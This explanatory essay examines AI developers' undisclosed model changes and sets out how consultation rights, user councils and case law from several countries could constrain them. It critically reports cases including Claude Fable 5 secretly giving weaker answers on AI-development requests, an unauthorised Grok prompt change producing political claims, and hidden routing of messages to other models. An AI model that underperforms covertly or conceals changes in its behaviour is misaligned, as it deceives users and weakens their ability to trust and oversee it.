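# Consultation rights and user advisory boards as checks on AI developers' undisclosed decisions

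## The decisions AI developers make out of users' sight

AI developers are the companies that train AI models and decide how those models behave and when to release and retire them. The best known include OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and xAI, which makes Grok. Their choices affect many people. When OpenAI put a new model behind ChatGPT in October 2026, it did not have to consult the chatbot's users, who numbered more than 1.2 billion a week according to the company's figure in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*.

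Many of the decisions AI developers make are undisclosed, meaning that the developer does not announce them before they take effect. Some are never made public, while others appear in release notes or a technical report the same day or weeks later. One proposed check is a consultation right, which would require the developer to ask users or an outside board before it decides. Judging that proposal requires knowing what the decisions are and what users can do about them now.

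### How a chatbot changes while its name stays the same

Developers can change the model behind a chatbot without changing its name. The most thorough way is to change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that it uses to turn an input into an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process in unusual detail. The company starts with a base model and trains it on ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. How much each signal counts affects the model's behaviour, so changing the balance can alter a chatbot's manner for all users at once.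 GPT-4o kept the same name through five major updates of this sort in its first year.

OpenAI brought a model called GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free tier on 7 October 2026 and replaced it on 29 October with a revised version of the same name, meant to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes the safety addendum that OpenAI published the same day. Answers to health questions were about 12% shorter, and the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model from August. Its score on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and on the harder questions from 27.2 to 22.8. These drops are modest, and many users may prefer the new version, but it was OpenAI that decided how to weigh brevity against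 accuracy.

Rewriting the system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation and normally hides from the user, is much quicker because it needs no training. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that somebody altered Grok's prompt on the social network X without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes how the chatbot began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. xAI responded by publishing its prompts and inviting comments on every change, which lets outsiders object but does not oblige xAI to wait for their comments.

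A developer can also send some messages to a different model without changing the original model or its prompt. In September 2025 OpenAI was testing a router that did this with messages on sensitive or emotional topics. Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who explained that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. The Decoder pointed out that users who did not ask would probably not notice the switch.

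The last route is new content rules. These often work through classifiers, automatic filters that detect a topic and then block, redirect or weaken the reply. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 and differs only in its extra safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos. On Fable, requests about cybersecurity or biology openly fell back to a less powerful model. Fable still answered requests about building frontier AI models, but deliberately less well and without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced the outcry over this to one paragraph of a 319-page system card, the safety document that developers publish with a new model. According to the original wording, quoted by Willison (2026), the hidden limit affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic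 apologised and changed the rule almost at once. An 11 June entry in the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that such requests now trigger a visible switch to a model from the older Opus line.

### Five kinds of undisclosed decision

The decisions that AI developers make in private, which include altering models people already use, fall into five kinds. Each kind has an example here from 2025 or 2026.

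- Changes in behaviour: OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond differently to people in distress, and published baseline safety measurements for the new version on 27 October, in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).
- Release: Anthropic announced its first Mythos model in April 2026 but kept it from the public because of the cybersecurity risks, as Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model* recounts, and two months later it judged a model of that class safe enough for general release with new safeguards.
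- Withdrawal: when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 it took GPT-4o and other older models away from ChatGPT users without warning, and within days it promised GPT-4o back, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.
- Internal use of unreleased models: by the time Anthropic published the system card for Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, its staff had already used the model to translate safety tests and to change the code of a commercial product.
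- Partnerships and permitted uses: in late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves, which Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites as an example of government by private meeting.

The kind of decision matters because different people bear the consequences. Subscribers know better than anyone what they lose when a model disappears or its manner changes, but they know nothing about how Anthropic's engineers use an unreleased model, and the risks of that use fall on the public at large. A release can affect both subscribers and other people, since a model that is good at finding software flaws can harm people who have never used a chatbot. Developers also have stronger reasons to keep internal use confidential than to keep a change of tone confidential.

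### Who gets asked today

Management normally makes these decisions under the supervision of the board of directors, which may take up the largest ones, and staff do the work below that level. In its 2025 account of how it reviewed updates to ChatGPT, OpenAI listed automated tests of ability and personality, hands-on sessions in which internal experts judged how a model felt to use, safety tests, and finally an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everybody else's. The A/B test involves users only as a source of measurements. Nobody tells them what is being decided, and they can object only by pressing a thumbs-down button.

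Developers sometimes use outside testers and experts. For Mythos 5, Anthropic drew on tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; and the company Andon Labs. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on its October 2025 update. These outsiders contribute evidence or expertise on a particular question, but the developer still decides what to do with it. Developers have also begun to consult each other more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin objects that the body is modeled on the US securities industry's self-regulator, which works only because a public agency oversees it, and that the AI companies' version has no such overseer.

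Developers rarely consult ordinary users about a planned change. OpenAI did so in November 2026, when it gave a small group of paying users an early version of a ChatGPT that merges its conversational and work modes, and invited their comments. TechRadar's *‘Every bit of personality I worked hard to craft is completely gone’* quotes scathing comments from early users who found the merged product colder and disliked sharing one usage allowance between the two modes. But OpenAI had already scheduled the change for December, so the trial left room to adjust the product but probably not to drop the idea.

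### What users have by default: terms, notice and exit

Without a right to be consulted, a user has a contract, some notice and the freedom to leave. The contract is the terms of service, which offer little protection against changes to the product. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to modify, suspend or discontinue its services at any time without notice, though the company says it will "strive" to give reasonable warning if it discontinues one. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply outside Europe, users get 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that materially harm them. If OpenAI discontinues a service, they get advance notice and a refund of any unused prepayment. Both companies promise 30 days' notice of a higher subscription price, but neither promises in these terms to announce a new version of a model.

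Business customers fare somewhat better because OpenAI promises in its services agreement to email them if an update materially reduces what the service can do. Consumers in Europe have legal protection under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019), which governs contracts for digital content and digital services. Member states have had to apply it since 1 January 2022.

Article 19 of the Directive sets conditions for a trader that supplies a digital service over a period of time and wants to change it beyond what is necessary to keep it in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the trader must explain the change clearly and comprehensibly. If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it in more than a minor way, the trader must also give notice reasonably in advance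 on a durable medium, such as an email. The notice must say what will change and when, and that the consumer may end the contract. The consumer can do so free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever comes later. The consumer does not have this right if the trader lets them keep the unmodified service at no additional cost and that service still meets the contract, an exception that bears directly on AI models.

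The law seems to have influenced the contracts. The 30 days' notice in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* appears to cover harmful changes to the services as well as to the terms. The same document lists "changes we make in the usual course of developing our Services" as one possible reason for a change. It is not obvious that a court would accept such a broad reason as valid.

Even on a generous reading, Article 19 gives consumers information and a way to end the contract, but no say in the decision. The trader decides before it sends the notice and has no duty to consider replies. Much also depends on what counts as "minor". A subscriber who thinks a revised chatbot has become less accurate can hardly prove it without test results that the developer holds. Limits present in a product from launch, like those in Fable 5, arguably do not count as a modification. The European Union also wanted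 the rules on modification "fully harmonised", which leaves member states little room to add a duty to consult.

Being able to leave is also less useful to some users than it might seem. Landes's *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* summarises a study of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after major changes to ChatGPT and to Replika, an AI companion app. Negative sentiment rose from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT communities and from 13% to 38% in the Replika ones. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are not typical users, so the figures are weak evidence of how common the reaction is. But a rival product can't replace the particular voice and shared history that these users miss. Researchers at the University of Surrey have recommended that companies consult users before changing such apps.

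So far, protest is what has reversed decisions. It brought GPT-4o back and exposed the hidden limits in Fable 5, in both cases within days and without any legal right. But protest comes after the change, and it needs people who notice the change and can make themselves heard. The critics of Fable 5 included prominent researchers and a former White House adviser. People outside a company cannot protest against an internal use they have never heard of. Three proposals would let people object before the decision is made.

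An external advisory board is a standing group of outsiders, usually experts, whom a company appoints to advise it. Its members can study confidential material and get to know the company over years, but they are chosen by the people they are supposed to question.

A user council is a standing group that represents a product's users, with members who are elected, appointed or chosen by lot. They know what it is like to depend on the product, which experts may not, but a few dozen people can't easily claim to represent a billion users.

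A developer can consult people before releasing a model without setting up a permanent body. It describes its plan to launch the model and takes comments before it decides. It can do the same before changing or withdrawing a model, and it can reach far more people this way than through a board or council.

In their usual form, all three leave the final decision with the developer, which can listen and then do what it had planned. The question for each is when consultation changes the developer's decision.

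## What a right to be consulted requires

A right to be consulted entitles people to hear about a proposed decision, to respond while it is still open, and to have their response considered. It does not change who makes the decision. Judges have worked out most of the detail in cases against public authorities over schools, care homes, welfare benefits and forests.

Their tests apply fairly well to an AI developer. Suppose a developer plans to make its chatbot less willing to discuss medication. The chatbot now answers questions about doses and about which drugs people can safely combine, but after the change it will give only general information and tell users to ask a pharmacist. The developer has promised to consult its thirty-member user council about changes in the chatbot's behaviour. It tells the council about this change on a Monday and launches the new version on Tuesday. The developer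 has certainly given the council notice, but whether it has consulted the council depends on what "consult" means.

### Consultation and its neighbours

Judges often borrow a definition of consultation from the New Zealand Court of Appeal's *Wellington International Airport Limited and others v Air New Zealand* (1993). A statute required the airport company to consult the airlines before it set landing fees, and the two sides disagreed about whether it had. The court adopted the trial judge's description, in which the consulting party states a proposal "not yet fully decided upon", listens, considers the replies and then decides. That party must do more than inform people, but it doesn't need their agreement. It may have a working plan, but it must be ready to change it and even to start again.

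Several other arrangements look similar from outside and give the other party more or less power.

| Arrangement | What the decision-maker must do | What the other party can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announce the decision before it takes effect | Nothing, though they can prepare or leave |
| Advice on request | Nothing, unless it chooses to ask | Nothing |
| Consultation | Explain an open proposal, allow time for replies, consider them, then decide | A decision made without hearing them |
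| Negotiation | Bargain in search of an agreement | A deal on terms they dislike, but not a decision the other side can take alone |
| Co-determination | Get the other side's agreement or an arbiter's ruling | Any decision by one side alone |
| Veto | Stop if the holder objects | The decision itself |
| Consent | Get a yes before acting | Anything they have not agreed to |

If the other party doesn't reply, a decision can go ahead when that party holds a veto, but not when its consent is required.

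For AI developers, the most important distinction is between consultation and advice on request, because much of their current contact with outsiders is advice on request. When OpenAI worked with mental health experts on its October 2025 update, it chose whom to ask and what to ask them. English courts give public bodies similar freedom. Local Government Lawyer's *Public Law Case Update Q2 2025* (2025) describes a challenge to the Home Office, which had discussed planned regulations with policing bodies but with nobody who represented protesters, a process the claimant called a one-sided consultation. The Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) reports that the Court of Appeal refused to accept that a public body which voluntarily seeks views on a fairly definite proposal must always meet the standards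 of a formal consultation.

Surveys usually fall outside the definition too. The UK government ran a 67-page survey of disabled people before it published a National Disability Strategy in 2021. A High Court judge ruled that the survey was a consultation, and a defective one because respondents were told too little about what the strategy might contain. The Court of Appeal's *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023) reversed that ruling. Although the government had used the word "consultation" several times, the judges looked at the substance and found that there was not yet a proposal to comment on. In their view, the legal standards apply only when an authority proposes a specific decision that is likely to affect particular people directly, usually for the worse. By that test, a developer that asks users what they want from a chatbot's health answers is gathering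 information, not consulting. The medication plan meets the test because it proposes to take away something people use.

Even then, English law imposes no general duty to consult. The Court of Appeal listed three sources of such a duty: a statute, a legitimate expectation based on a promise or a consistent past practice, and circumstances in which failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. A public authority that made the same promise as the invented developer would probably have to consult, but it would not have to follow the responses.

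### The four Gunning criteria

The standards come from a 1985 dispute about schools in the London borough of Brent, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*. The council wanted to close some schools and merge them with others. On 4 or 5 June, most parents received a short document with very little information about costs, and they had to reply by 15 June. In July the council adopted a plan that differed from the one it had sent them. Stephen Sedley, the challengers' barrister, argued that a consultation needs four things to be meaningful, and the judge quashed the decision. The Supreme Court endorsed Sedley's list in 2014.

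**The proposal must still be at a formative stage.** The disability survey came too early, before there was anything to explain. The medication notice almost certainly comes too late, because a company that will launch on Tuesday has already trained and tested the new version and has probably told its support staff what to say. If the managers were willing to delay the launch, the notice might still meet this criterion and fail only because it leaves too little time.

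Consulting earlier does not solve the problem by itself. Suppose the developer goes to the council six weeks ahead, but its executives have already approved the restriction and only the wording of the refusal message remains open. The council has plenty of time, but the consultation still fails the first criterion, at least for the restriction.

**The proposer must give sufficient reasons.** People need enough information to respond intelligently. Under the standard formula, from a 1999 case about a home for severely disabled patients, the authority must tell them clearly what proposal it is considering and exactly why. It need not publish every submission it receives or all the advice it has taken, which matters to companies with confidential information.

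The reasons given for a proposal must also be the real ones. The High Court's *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025) concerned a plan to tighten the test that decides which sick and disabled people must prepare for work. Some stood to lose about £390 a month. Ministers presented the plan as a way to help people into jobs now that home working was common. The judge concluded from internal documents that cutting spending was, or soon became, at least as important a motive. In one submission, officials noted that they would need evidence "to establish a rationale beyond cost-savings".

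Suppose the developer consults the council in good time but says only that it is "improving the safety of health answers". This fails the second criterion because nobody could guess from it that the chatbot will stop checking drug combinations. The developer also fails the criterion if it describes the restriction fully but cites only medical risk, when fear of lawsuits weighed just as heavily. The council will then spend its time arguing about error rates, but if it had known about the fear of lawsuits, it might have suggested clearer warnings or a different contract with users.

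**Consultees must have adequate time.** English judges have said that consultees need enough time for the consultation to serve its purpose, not ample time. Parents in Brent had about ten days. The benefits consultation ran for just under eight weeks, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the judge saw a strong basis for considering that too short for such significant proposals. He also found that the government had not explained the proposals adequately, and ruled the consultation unlawful. The government was largely responsible for the hurry. Ministers wanted to count the savings in an autumn budget statement, although nothing would change for claimants until 2025 at the earliest. Civil servants had warned in emails that the autumn timetable would not comply with Gunning.

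AI developers also set their own launch dates, so a crowded release calendar is a weak excuse for giving the council one evening to reply. In that time, its thirty members cannot consult a pharmacist or find out how other users rely on the answers. The Monday case therefore fails the third criterion, however good the explanation is. Two or three weeks might be enough if the developer supplies its test results at the start.

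**The decision-maker must conscientiously take the responses into account.** This is the hardest of the four requirements to check, because it concerns what the decision-makers are thinking. Goudie's *Consultation* (2025) quotes a judge in a case about school inspections who said that this requirement and the first are interrelated, since an authority needs a definite proposal to give the responses a focus and an open mind for them to have an effect.

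Suppose the developer meets the first three criteria. The council reports that people with several prescriptions use the chatbot to spot dangerous combinations, and it asks for an exception. If the product team files the report unread, the developer fails the fourth criterion. If the team builds the exception, finds that users can easily exploit it to obtain dangerous doses, and launches the restriction without it, the developer meets all four, because consultation permits it to overrule the council. Outsiders can't tell the two cases apart unless the developer says what it did with the advice, and Sedley's list doesn't require it to respond with reasons.

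Courts also apply the list with some leniency. A consultation is not unlawful just because it could have been better. The High Court noted in the benefits case that judges who strike one down have usually found that something went "clearly and radically wrong".

### Must the proposer disclose the options it rejected?

A body can meet all four criteria on a narrow reading and still leave the important question out of the consultation. The UK Supreme Court addressed this problem in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Until April 2013, a national scheme relieved poorer households of council tax (a local property tax), and central government repaid councils in full. The government then cut the funding by about 10% and told each council to write its own scheme. Parliament required the councils to consult on their drafts.

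Haringey, in north London, delivered a letter and a booklet to the 36,000 households that received the relief. It explained that the government was providing less money and that "this means" claimants of working age would receive about a fifth less help on average. The questionnaire asked how to share out the loss. It did not mention that Haringey could instead raise council tax, cut services or draw on its reserves, though 58% of English councils found at least part of the money in these ways.

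Haringey received 1,287 responses, which led it to protect disabled people as well as pensioners in the final scheme. The Supreme Court still unanimously held the consultation unlawful. Residents had influenced a detail, but the council had treated the main choice as if the government had already made it. The lower courts had thought the alternatives too obvious to need mentioning. Lord Wilson doubted this because only about twenty responses raised them, and he added that residents could hardly have known why Haringey had rejected the alternatives.

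The judges reached this result for different reasons. Lord Wilson relied on a general duty of fairness, under which, in his view, an authority must do more when it takes away an existing benefit than when it refuses a new one. Lord Reed relied on the purpose of the statute, which was to let the public take part in the decision, and held that people cannot do so without an outline of the realistic alternatives. Two other judges agreed with both of them. Clayton (2015), in *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court*, found Lord Wilson's position somewhat ambiguous, because Lord Wilson concluded only that fairness will "sometimes" require consultation on discarded options as well as the preferred one. Shortly before this decision, in a case against the London Metal Exchange, the Court of Appeal had held that leaving out alternatives makes a consultation unfair only in exceptional cases (Local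 Government Lawyer, *There is no alternative*). The law therefore gives no firm rule on when alternatives must be included, but the risk of unfairness is greatest when the consultation document presents a choice as a necessity.

Developers can easily repeat Haringey's mistake of leaving out the alternatives, because safety measures sound necessary. "Our tests found dangerous answers about doses, so the chatbot will stop discussing doses" omits at least two other options: a prominent warning and a block limited to the most dangerous drugs. The developer may have good reasons to reject both, and it could state them in a paragraph. Lord Wilson pointed to Birmingham, which explained in a few lines of its consultation paper that keeping the old level of support would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or some of each.

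### Haida Nation and the sliding scale

English judges adjust the four criteria to the circumstances but say little about how, and Canadian law is more explicit. The Haida people have claimed title to the islands of Haida Gwaii, off British Columbia, for more than a century, and old-growth red cedar is central to their culture. The province had licensed a forestry company to log a large area there. It replaced the licence several times and in 1999 approved its transfer to Weyerhaeuser over Haida objections. Proving title in court would take many years, and by then the old trees might be gone.

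In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the province had to consult the Haida even though they had not yet proved their claim. This duty rests on the honour of the Crown, the state's obligation to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. The duty arises when the government knows, or ought to know, of a possible Indigenous right and is considering an action that might harm that right.

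The depth of consultation required depends on how strong the claim appears at first sight and how serious the harm would be. For a weak claim or a minor intrusion, the government may need only to give notice, disclose information and discuss any issues raised in response. If the claim is strong and money could not repair the damage, the government may have to take formal submissions, give the group a formal part in the decision process, and publish written reasons that show what effect its concerns had. In some cases the government must also change its plan, which the court called accommodation.

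Even the strongest duty on the scale does not give the group a veto. The court said that neither side has a duty to agree, and that a group with an unproven claim cannot block the use of the land. This is much weaker than free, prior and informed consent, the standard that many Indigenous peoples demand.

The province denied that it owed the Haida any duty before they had proved their claim, and it pointed out that it consulted them about individual cutting permits. The court replied that the licence was the strategic decision, because the planning done under it largely determined how much timber the company could cut each year. Consultation about permits came too late to affect that. An AI developer also has to choose when to consult. The decision that matters for the medication answers is what to reward in training. By launch week, the company has already made that decision, and only smaller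 ones comparable to the cutting permits are left.

Chatbot users have nothing like the Haida's claim, which rests on occupation of the islands before any European arrived and on a constitutional guarantee. But a developer could use the same method to decide how much consultation a change requires, replacing the strength of a legal claim with how heavily people depend on the feature and whether they have a substitute. Making answers slightly shorter would then call for a notice and an address for complaints. The medication change would call for much more, because some users may have no pharmacist within reach and a missed drug interaction can cause permanent harm. It would justify several weeks of consultation, access to the test results, and a written reply to the council's report. Delay can also cause harm, so if the chatbot is giving out lethal doses, the developer should restrict it at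 once and consult about whether the restriction should stay.

### Do these duties fit a private company that ships every week?

Judges made these rules for public authorities, which can tax people and close their schools, and whose citizens cannot easily switch to another authority. A chatbot company has competitors, and it may change its product every week. Eight weeks of consultation on each change would stop development or, more likely, reduce consultation to a formality. *Haida Nation* supports this objection, because the Supreme Court of Canada held that Weyerhaeuser, as a private company, owed the Haida no duty to consult. The honour of the Crown, on which the duty rests, binds only the state.

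That ruling settles where this particular duty comes from, but it does not show that companies are unable to consult. Weyerhaeuser's licence already required it to specify how it would identify and consult Indigenous people with an interest in the area, and the court noted that governments often delegate the practical side of consultation to industry. In the Wellington case, a statute placed the duty directly on the airport operator, according to the headnote of the New Zealand Court of Appeal judgment. An airport is an imperfect precedent, since it has a few expert customers and little competition, while a chatbot may have a billion users who know little about how it works. But the case shows that a legislature can impose such a duty on a company that sets the terms of a service.

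The duty to consult has no fixed length, which weakens the complaint about speed. The New Zealand Court of Appeal accepted that one telephone call may be enough in some situations and that others may take years of formal meetings. Most weekly releases fix bugs or alter details, and a line in the release notes would be enough for those. Large changes in behaviour are rarer. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. A developer could consult properly on changes of that size and release the rest as usual.

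Scaling consultation to the seriousness of a change requires someone to judge how serious the change is. A developer that judges its own changes has an incentive to call the medication restriction a routine safety fix and send the council only a notice. The Canadian judges foresaw a similar problem. They would give the government some latitude in how it consults, provided the process is reasonable, but a court would probably substitute its own view if the government misjudged the seriousness of the claim or the harm. A consultation right for chatbot users would likewise need to let the developer choose the format and let someone else correct its judgment of how serious a change is.

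## What makes the right binding

The developer in the medication example promised to consult its user council. If it breaks that promise, the council's position depends on whether anyone can enforce the promise and which duty they can enforce.

The duty to ask requires the developer to put its proposal to the council in time and with enough information. The duty to answer requires it to reply to the council's advice with reasons. The duty to follow requires it to do what the council advised. A council that can enforce the duty to ask can delay the restriction on medication answers until the developer has heard its views. If it can also enforce the duty to answer, it can get a written explanation of why the developer rejected an exception for people with several prescriptions. The developer may still launch exactly what it had planned after that, because only the duty to follow would give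 the council a veto.

Workplace law in several countries, for example, requires employers to consult staff representatives about new technology, and some representatives have gone to court over AI.

### French works councils and AI tools

French companies with at least 50 employees must consult an elected works council before they introduce new technologies. The Labour Code, which the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026* (2026) quotes, gives the council a right to sufficient time and precise written information. It also requires the employer to report what it did with the council's advice and why. The employer does not have to follow that advice, and the law firm Ogletree Deakins explains that it can deploy a tool the council has opposed.

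The council also cannot block a project by staying silent. If it gives no opinion within a set period, usually one month, or two if it has called in an expert, its silence legally counts as a negative opinion and the employer may go ahead.

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2024), ruled on a home-care group that had reorganised a meal delivery service without consulting its works council. The court held that skipping a compulsory consultation is a "manifestly unlawful" disturbance, which means a judge in urgent proceedings can order the employer to consult and can suspend the project in the meantime. But the court let stand a refusal to award the council damages.

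On 14 February 2025, a judge in Nanterre applied these rules to AI. The heading of the order, the Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), identifies the employer as the insurer MetLife. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* sets out the chronology. In January 2024, the company told its works council that it planned to introduce several AI applications, but maintained that it only had to inform the council, not consult it. The council asked repeatedly for a consultation and sued in June. Management opened one in September, but the council went back to court in November because staff were already using the tools.

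The company replied that it was only running tests. The judge disagreed because so many people were involved. Everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, which detects forged documents, and the whole communications department had received training in Synthesia, which generates videos. He concluded that this was a first stage of deployment and suspended the tools until the consultation ended. According to Ogletree Deakins, the penalty for disobeying was €1,000 per day and per violation for 90 days, while the council had asked for €50,000. The company also had to pay the council €5,000, which the legal journal Semaine sociale Lamy (2025) describes as provisional damages.

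Employers can still run real trials. In February 2026 a Paris judge ruled against a works council that wanted to be consulted about Microsoft's Copilot assistant. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports that the trial was voluntary and planned to last four months, and that the company had not yet decided whether to deploy the tool. AI developers would need the same distinction between a trial and a deployment. An A/B test that helps a developer decide whether to change its chatbot resembles the Copilot trial. A gradual rollout of a version it has already chosen, first to 5% of users and then to 20%, looks more like MetLife's "pilot phase".

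French judges have also had to decide when a changed tool counts as a new one. France Télévisions, the public broadcaster, consulted its works council in 2022 about a chatbot that answers staff questions on pay and leave. In 2025 it rebuilt the chatbot on a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT. In the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025), the judge found that the new version mainly added topics and documents, and required no second consultation. She did require consultation on MedIAGen, a platform where staff could use generative AI and build their own assistants. About 800 people had used it since 2024, and the company was about to offer it to everyone. She suspended the rollout until the council could give its opinion, with a penalty of €1,500 a day for up to six months, but awarded no damages.

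In the Nanterre order of January 2026, the judge gave more weight to how software would be used than to its technology. CS Group, a software company, wanted new programs to replace one that stored employees' skills and produced their CVs. The old program already used AI, and the evidence suggested that the new ones did not do much more. But the old program had served only two business units, and the new ones would cover all staff and feed into annual appraisals. The judge ordered a consultation and suspended the rollout. Use is probably the better test for chatbots too, since a developer can replace a model without much effect on users, or change a few lines of a prompt and affect them a great deal.

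The courts have generally read the duty broadly. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) describes a judgment of 21 May 2026 in which the Paris Court of Appeal suspended AI tools at a media company. The judges held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, however common it is elsewhere, and that some journalists' earlier use of AI on their own initiative made no difference.

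Some lawyers think the judges have gone too far. In CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*, the law professor Grégoire Loiseau objects that the Paris judge in the France Télévisions case ordered a consultation although she admitted that nobody yet knew precisely how the platform would affect staff. He thinks a council should first have to identify a foreseeable risk. That requirement would spare employers some pointless procedures, but chatbot users would struggle to meet it because the developer holds most of the evidence about risk.

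None of these orders settled whether the tools were good or bad for staff, and they don't show whether any employer changed its plans after listening to staff. A court needs other grounds to judge the plan itself. In a separate case, reported in AFP's *L'Usine nouvelle, LSA*, a court in Créteil saw a serious risk to employees' health at the press group Gisi and suspended eight AI-related job cuts until the company had completed full tests.

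### German co-determination and the Hamburg ChatGPT case

German works councils have a stronger right, called co-determination, over a shorter list of decisions. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technical devices that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

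For other uses of AI, the Act gives weaker rights. Section 90 requires the employer to inform the council about planned working methods that involve AI, and to discuss them early enough for its suggestions to affect the plan. The fine for failing to inform the council properly is at most €10,000. Since 2021, Section 80(3) has presumed that a council needs an expert when it has to assess an AI system. The employer pays the expert, but the two sides must agree on the person and the fee. Zöllner (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*, notes that the federal law for public-sector staff has no such rules on AI, and that some observers want parliament to add them.

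A ruling by the Hamburg labour court on 16 January 2024 shows the limits of co-determination. A global maker of medical technology had encouraged its staff to use ChatGPT and published guidelines on its use. According to Fingerle and Schubert (2024), use was voluntary, through private accounts that employees paid for themselves. The works council asked for an urgent order to prohibit it, but the court refused. Employment Law Worldview reports that the court found no right of co-determination on any of the three grounds it considered, namely conduct at work, monitoring and health protection. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that, in the court's view, voluntary use of ChatGPT through a browser did not allow the employer to monitor its staff. The result might well be different if the company provided the accounts, since Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024) limits the ruling to employers that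 offer no AI infrastructure of their own.

The media company in the Paris appeal had also regulated its journalists' use of ChatGPT through an internal policy, but its works council obtained a suspension despite having a weaker right than the other council, which got nothing. The cases differ, however, because the French company had also built its own editorial assistant. A legislature that gave chatbot users a veto would probably limit it to a few kinds of decision, which would give developers good reason to argue that their plans fell outside the list. A duty to consult users can cover far more decisions because it constrains developers less.

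### Clyde River: an approval quashed for poor consultation

A French suspension ends once the employer has consulted. Canadian courts can go further and quash the decision, so the applicant has to start again. In 2014 the National Energy Board, then Canada's energy regulator, allowed a group of companies to look for oil and gas off Baffin Island by sending sound waves into the seabed. The blasts could injure whales and seals, which the Inuit of Clyde River have a treaty right to hunt.

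When the Inuit asked about the effects, the companies produced a 3,926-page document, with very little of it translated into Inuktitut. Many residents had internet connections too slow to download it. The board held no oral hearing, gave the Inuit no money to take part, and studied the environment in general instead of the treaty rights. In *Clyde River (Hamlet) v. Petroleum Geo-Services Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously quashed the permit. It added that when an Indigenous group raises concerns about consultation in a serious case, the regulator must explain how it dealt with them, which amounts to an enforceable duty to answer.

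On the same day, the court upheld the approval of a pipeline project that the Chippewas of the Thames First Nation had opposed. In that case, the board had held a hearing, funded the First Nation's participation and given written reasons. Both groups had objected, but the outcomes differed because the regulator had treated them differently.

### Four ways to bind an AI developer

No works council or treaty gives chatbot users a right to be consulted. English courts sometimes hold a public authority to its promise to consult, but that doctrine does not extend to private companies. A developer's duty to consult would have to come from another source, and each possible source gives different people the right to sue.

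A statute can bind every developer in a country, including those that would never volunteer, and can give users, a user council, a consumer organisation or a regulator the right to sue. The French Labour Code makes the works council a legal person with its own budget, so it can go to court in its own name, which an informal group of thirty chatbot users could not easily do.

**A contract with a separate legal body**, such as a foundation that runs the user council, needs no new law. Meta used a trust to fund its Oversight Board. The foundation could sue if the developer broke the contract, but users generally could not unless the contract gave them that right. Ordinary damages might be close to zero, because the foundation loses hardly any money when the developer ignores it. The contract should therefore provide for suspension or set damages in advance. It should also guarantee the foundation's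 funding, or the foundation may hesitate to sue the company that pays for it.

**A corporate charter** can require consultation before certain decisions, or give an outside body power over the board, as Anthropic's does. Changing a charter normally takes a shareholder vote, so management cannot drop the duty alone. But the people who can enforce a charter are mostly shareholders and directors. Many AI developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. In Delaware, only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is listed, can sue over how the directors weigh the two.

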